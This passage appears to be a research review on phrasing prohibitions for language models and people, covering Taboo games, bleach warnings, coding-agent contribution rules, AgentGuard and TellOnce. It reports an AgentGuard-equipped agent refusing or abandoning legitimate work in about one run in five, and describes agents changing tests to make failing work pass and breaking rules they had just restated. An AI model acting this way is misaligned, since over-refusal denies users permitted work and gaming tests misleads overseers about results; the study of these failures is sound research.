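#### The rule missing from the prompt

Players also can't say the target word. Candussio and colleagues left this rule out of the prompt to see how often the models would break it. Without reasoning and without the list, gpt-oss-20b leaked the target word in 12.9% of its descriptions. When software blocked the forbidden words while the model was writing, the figure rose to 17.5%, and these leaks accounted for nearly all the remaining failures. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt reduced the leaks to 3.1%, perhaps because the list made the kind of game clearer.

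#### Useful descriptions

A model can comply with the rules by giving almost no information in its description. People guessed the target from 23.4% of the descriptions that models wrote with the list in the prompt, and from 38.1% of those written with the blocking software. They guessed it from 85% of the descriptions that other people had written with care. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model with the list becomes too cautious and gives too little information. Compliance rates alone therefore overstate how well the prohibition worked.

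Outside games, people also ban words that a model couldn't identify from a general request. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an AI companion whose prompt forbade poetic language and named particular words to avoid. The companion used those words 9 to 15 times less often in its replies than in accounts of itself that it wrote without the ban, though part of the difference may be because replies and self-accounts are different kinds of text. Ellipses, which the prompt also banned by name, still appeared in 13.0% of replies.

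### Hazards and rules that the reader doesn't know about

Household bleach gives off toxic gas when it mixes with ammonia or with an acidic toilet cleaner. Someone can follow the instruction "Clean the bath with bleach" and still add a second product to clean it better. In the manuals that Vander Linden and Di Eugenio studied, nearly every "don't" concerned an act the reader wouldn't have known was harmful.

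"Use one product at a time, and rinse thoroughly before using another" is a good affirmative instruction for this hazard, and it also covers dangerous combinations the writer hasn't thought of. But a reader who doesn't know about the gas may think the rinse is only for neatness and skip it.

The warning "Do not mix bleach with ammonia" helps only people who know where ammonia is found. Some glass cleaners contain it, and a used cat litter tray may too. A warning that mentions glass cleaner and litter trays is more useful to someone using bleach than one that mentions only ammonia.

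Even a clear prohibition may not prevent the forbidden act. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects' rules for contributions made with AI. Some rules required the agent to refuse the task, but none of the agents did so without help. They opened the file with the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 runs, so in most cases they probably didn't know about the rule.

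Quoting the prohibition in the prompt barely helped. Three of the agents still never refused, and the one using GPT-5.5 refused only 10% of the time. Quoting a rule that required agents to disclose the use of AI worked much better, raising compliance from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This may be because refusing means giving up the job the user asked for, while disclosure only adds a step.

### What experts know not to do

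Minsky (1994) argued in *Negative Expertise* that much of human knowledge is about what not to do. This knowledge is hard to study because it doesn't show in behaviour. Someone watching a guide cross a frozen lake sees the safe route but doesn't learn where the ice is thin.

Minsky criticised the expert systems of the time, programs built from specialists' rules, for storing almost all their knowledge in the form "If X happens, do Y". They left out rules such as "If you are close to a precipice, don't walk toward it." A set of affirmative instructions based on what an expert visibly does would have the same gap.

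For Minsky, the most efficient negative knowledge keeps a bad option from coming up at all. People leaving a room, for example, don't normally consider jumping out of the window. Unlike the monitor in Wegner's theory, an expert with this kind of knowledge wouldn't have to keep looking for the forbidden thought. But a beginner hasn't yet learned which options to ignore, so someone has to point them out. Minsky's essay reports no experiments.

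#### Learning from mistakes

Experiments in mathematics teaching have tested whether pupils benefit from seeing mistakes. Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, taught 74 American fourth- and fifth-graders about the size of decimals. A common mistake is to think 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. One group compared incorrect examples with correct ones, and the other compared pairs of correct examples.

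In a 2012 study by Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, pupils who saw both correct examples and mistakes learned the correct procedures and remembered the key concepts better than pupils who saw only correct examples. They also talked about correct concepts more often when explaining the examples. The study resembles C − A in the four-condition comparison, because only one group also saw what to avoid.

Later studies were less encouraging about incorrect examples. *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* followed 342 pupils who studied for about two hours. Some compared incorrect and correct examples, some studied them one after another, and the rest saw only correct examples. Overall, the groups did not differ in their knowledge or in how often they made errors based on misconceptions. *Can Feedback, Correct, and Incorrect Worked Examples Improve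 Numerical Magnitude Estimation Precision?* (Fitzsimmons, Morehead and colleagues, 2021) found that correct examples improved people's estimates of the size of numbers but incorrect ones did not.

In the study of 342 pupils, those who saw incorrect examples made no more of these errors than the others, which gives little support to some teachers' worry that pupils will copy the mistakes they see. The study also doesn't show that pupils need to see mistakes. A pupil who understands decimals can work out that 0.25 is smaller than 0.7 without seeing anyone get it wrong, but nobody can work out which five words are on a card from what they know about bees.

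### Adding a substitute or a reason

One answer is to combine a prohibition with an affirmative instruction, but no experiment on language models seems to have compared the combination with each of them alone on the same task.

The closest study is *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which examined models given personas. A model told to play someone who likes taking risks may also change its answers to questions unrelated to risk. Researchers tried several instructions for containing this influence in 18 test cases with risk-related and frugal personas. A purely negative instruction worked in 5 cases, a rule limiting where the persona applied worked in 8, and an instruction about how to behave elsewhere worked in 14. Combining that last instruction with the limiting rule also worked in 14.

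Here the substitute produced nearly all of the effect, but the limiting rule helped when a persona's own description covered the task that the persona wasn't meant to affect. With a flamboyant persona, the substitute and the limiting rule together worked in 9 of 13 cases, while the substitute alone worked in none. The limit seems to matter most when the reader has good reason to think that the writer wants the forbidden behaviour. The limiting rule differed from the purely negative instruction, so these results don't show what adding that instruction would have done.

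Another option is to give the reason for a rule. Someone who knows that bleach can produce toxic gas has a reason to rinse the bath, and may be wary of products that the warning doesn't list. Tsuchida and colleagues tested this approach with their rule about adding a comment to every new or changed function. One version explained that an audit system used the comment to find functions an agent had touched. Another began with the condition "If you add or modify a Python function". The table gives the percentage of sessions in which each model complied.

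| Model | Direct instruction | With a reason | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Giving a reason helped one model, hurt another and made no significant difference to the other two. The reason was attached to an affirmative instruction, so the study can't show whether explaining a prohibition helps. The task also didn't include unlisted cases, where a reason should be most useful. The conditional wording had a more consistent effect, as three of the four models complied with it significantly less than with the direct instruction.

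### AgentGuard's five-part rules

*AgentGuard* cites Zhang and colleagues' finding in favour of prohibitions, but its rules also give an alternative to the forbidden act. The paper gives this simplified example for an agent that has to fix a bug.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| When | The task calls for a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug |
| Do not | Change what the test checks in order to get around the failure |
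| Unless | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test |
| Instead | Fix the code and run the test again |
| Apply at | Changing the project and checking the result |

An agent told only that the test should pass could change the test and treat the job as done. The prohibition makes clear that this shortcut is a failure, and the exception still allows the agent to correct a test that is wrong.

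The researchers derived 15 such rules from 461 recorded failures on 282 tasks. The agent loads only the rules for the kind of work it is about to do, so it doesn't read about forbidden acts irrelevant to the task. It still has to judge whether each condition applies, and Tsuchida and colleagues' results for conditional wording suggest this may be difficult.

Loweimi and colleagues warn that one exception in a prompt often leads to another, until the rare cases hide the main instruction. They recommend adding an exception only after a real failure shows that it is needed. *AgentGuard* takes its prohibitions from real failures, but it adds exceptions wherever a task could authorise the forbidden act.

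The researchers then tested the rules on 100 new tasks. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on each task six times, three with the rules and three without. Every task was otherwise legitimate work that included a trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction.

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Took at least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
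| Handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Finished all the legitimate work that was possible | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded on every count | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules prevented many failures, but they also made the agent give up on legitimate work in nearly one run in five. The rules' "unless" and "instead" parts should guard against this, so the agent may have overlooked them or applied the prohibitions too broadly. The amount of legitimate work completed fell by seven points, but the fall was not statistically significant.

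The three people who judged the runs could see which ones included the rules. The study also didn't test the rules without their substitutes, or the substitutes alone, so its results don't show that the combination caused the improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that random rule files worked as well as chosen ones, so *AgentGuard* should also have tested unrelated rules of similar length.

### Moving the banned list into a separate check

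A writer can also work from an affirmative instruction, and someone else can check the result against the banned list. This keeps the list from priming the writer, at least until the checker finds something to correct. Minsky proposed a similar division within the mind. One part acts on the world, and a second watches only the first part and steps in when the first part seems stuck or keeps repeating itself.

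Kamzela, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *SRS-Stories*, used a separate check to produce stories for language learners. Each story could use only words the learner already knew, plus ten new ones. The check worked as follows:

1. A language model writes the story.
2. An ordinary program compares every word with the permitted vocabulary.
3. The model receives a list of the words that failed and replaces them with simpler ones.
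4. The program checks the story again, for up to five rounds.

After this process, only 0.64% of the words in English stories for lower-intermediate learners were outside the permitted vocabulary. An older method that blocks unwanted words while the model is writing left 6.71% outside it, and produced stories that were less grammatical and less coherent. The study doesn't give a figure for the stories before checking, so it can't show how many words the check removed.

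Naming the unwanted words in the third step evidently didn't stop the model from replacing them. The results were worse when the model had to list synonyms for the failed words before rewriting, with 5.03% of the final words outside the vocabulary. A substitute can break the same rule as the word it replaces, and these synonyms may also have been too difficult.

#### Checking while the model writes

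In the Taboo study, one blocking program checked each word as soon as the model finished it. If the word was forbidden or shared a root with a forbidden word, the program went back to the start of that word and made the model begin differently. With this check, 96.4% of Gemma's descriptions complied, and every failure used the target word.

A cruder version blocked suspicious tokens in advance. One card's list included the Italian exclamation "per la miseria", so the software treated "per" and "la", the ordinary words for "for" and "the", as forbidden. It blocked 2,171 tokens, including many that only began with the same letters. So even a program that applies a prohibition without error can block far more than the writer intended.

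#### Rules with and without checks

Checking many rules takes more judgement than a word list can provide. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing, into rules for later tasks. The system checks some rules with simple programs and others with a language model. If it can't produce a reliable check for a rule, it only gives the agent the rule as text.

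Zhou and colleagues compared the full system with one that gave the agent the same relevant rules but didn't check its responses against them. On one benchmark, checking and revision reduced the share of responses with a violation from 49.8% to 34.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 55.5% to 39.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 84.7% to 68.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a travel-planning benchmark, where violations were already below 18%, the improvement was at most 2.7 percentage points.

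The agents' prompts contained the rules in both conditions, so this experiment measures the benefit of checking, not the benefit of hiding the prohibition from the writer. But it shows that missing information isn't the only problem. In an earlier test by the same researchers, agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it.

The checker still needs to know what to look for. The test in Yu and colleagues' tender system needed no list of forbidden phrases because anyone could recognise the fault by deleting the customer's own words. No similar test would identify the five arbitrary words on a Taboo card.

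A check on the finished work also comes too late for acts that nobody can undo. A model can rewrite a paragraph that contains "honey", but it may not be able to restore a deleted file. These cases need a check before the agent acts, and *TellOnce* can reject some actions at that point. Someone cleaning a bath usually has no such check, so the warning about bleach has to be on the bottle.
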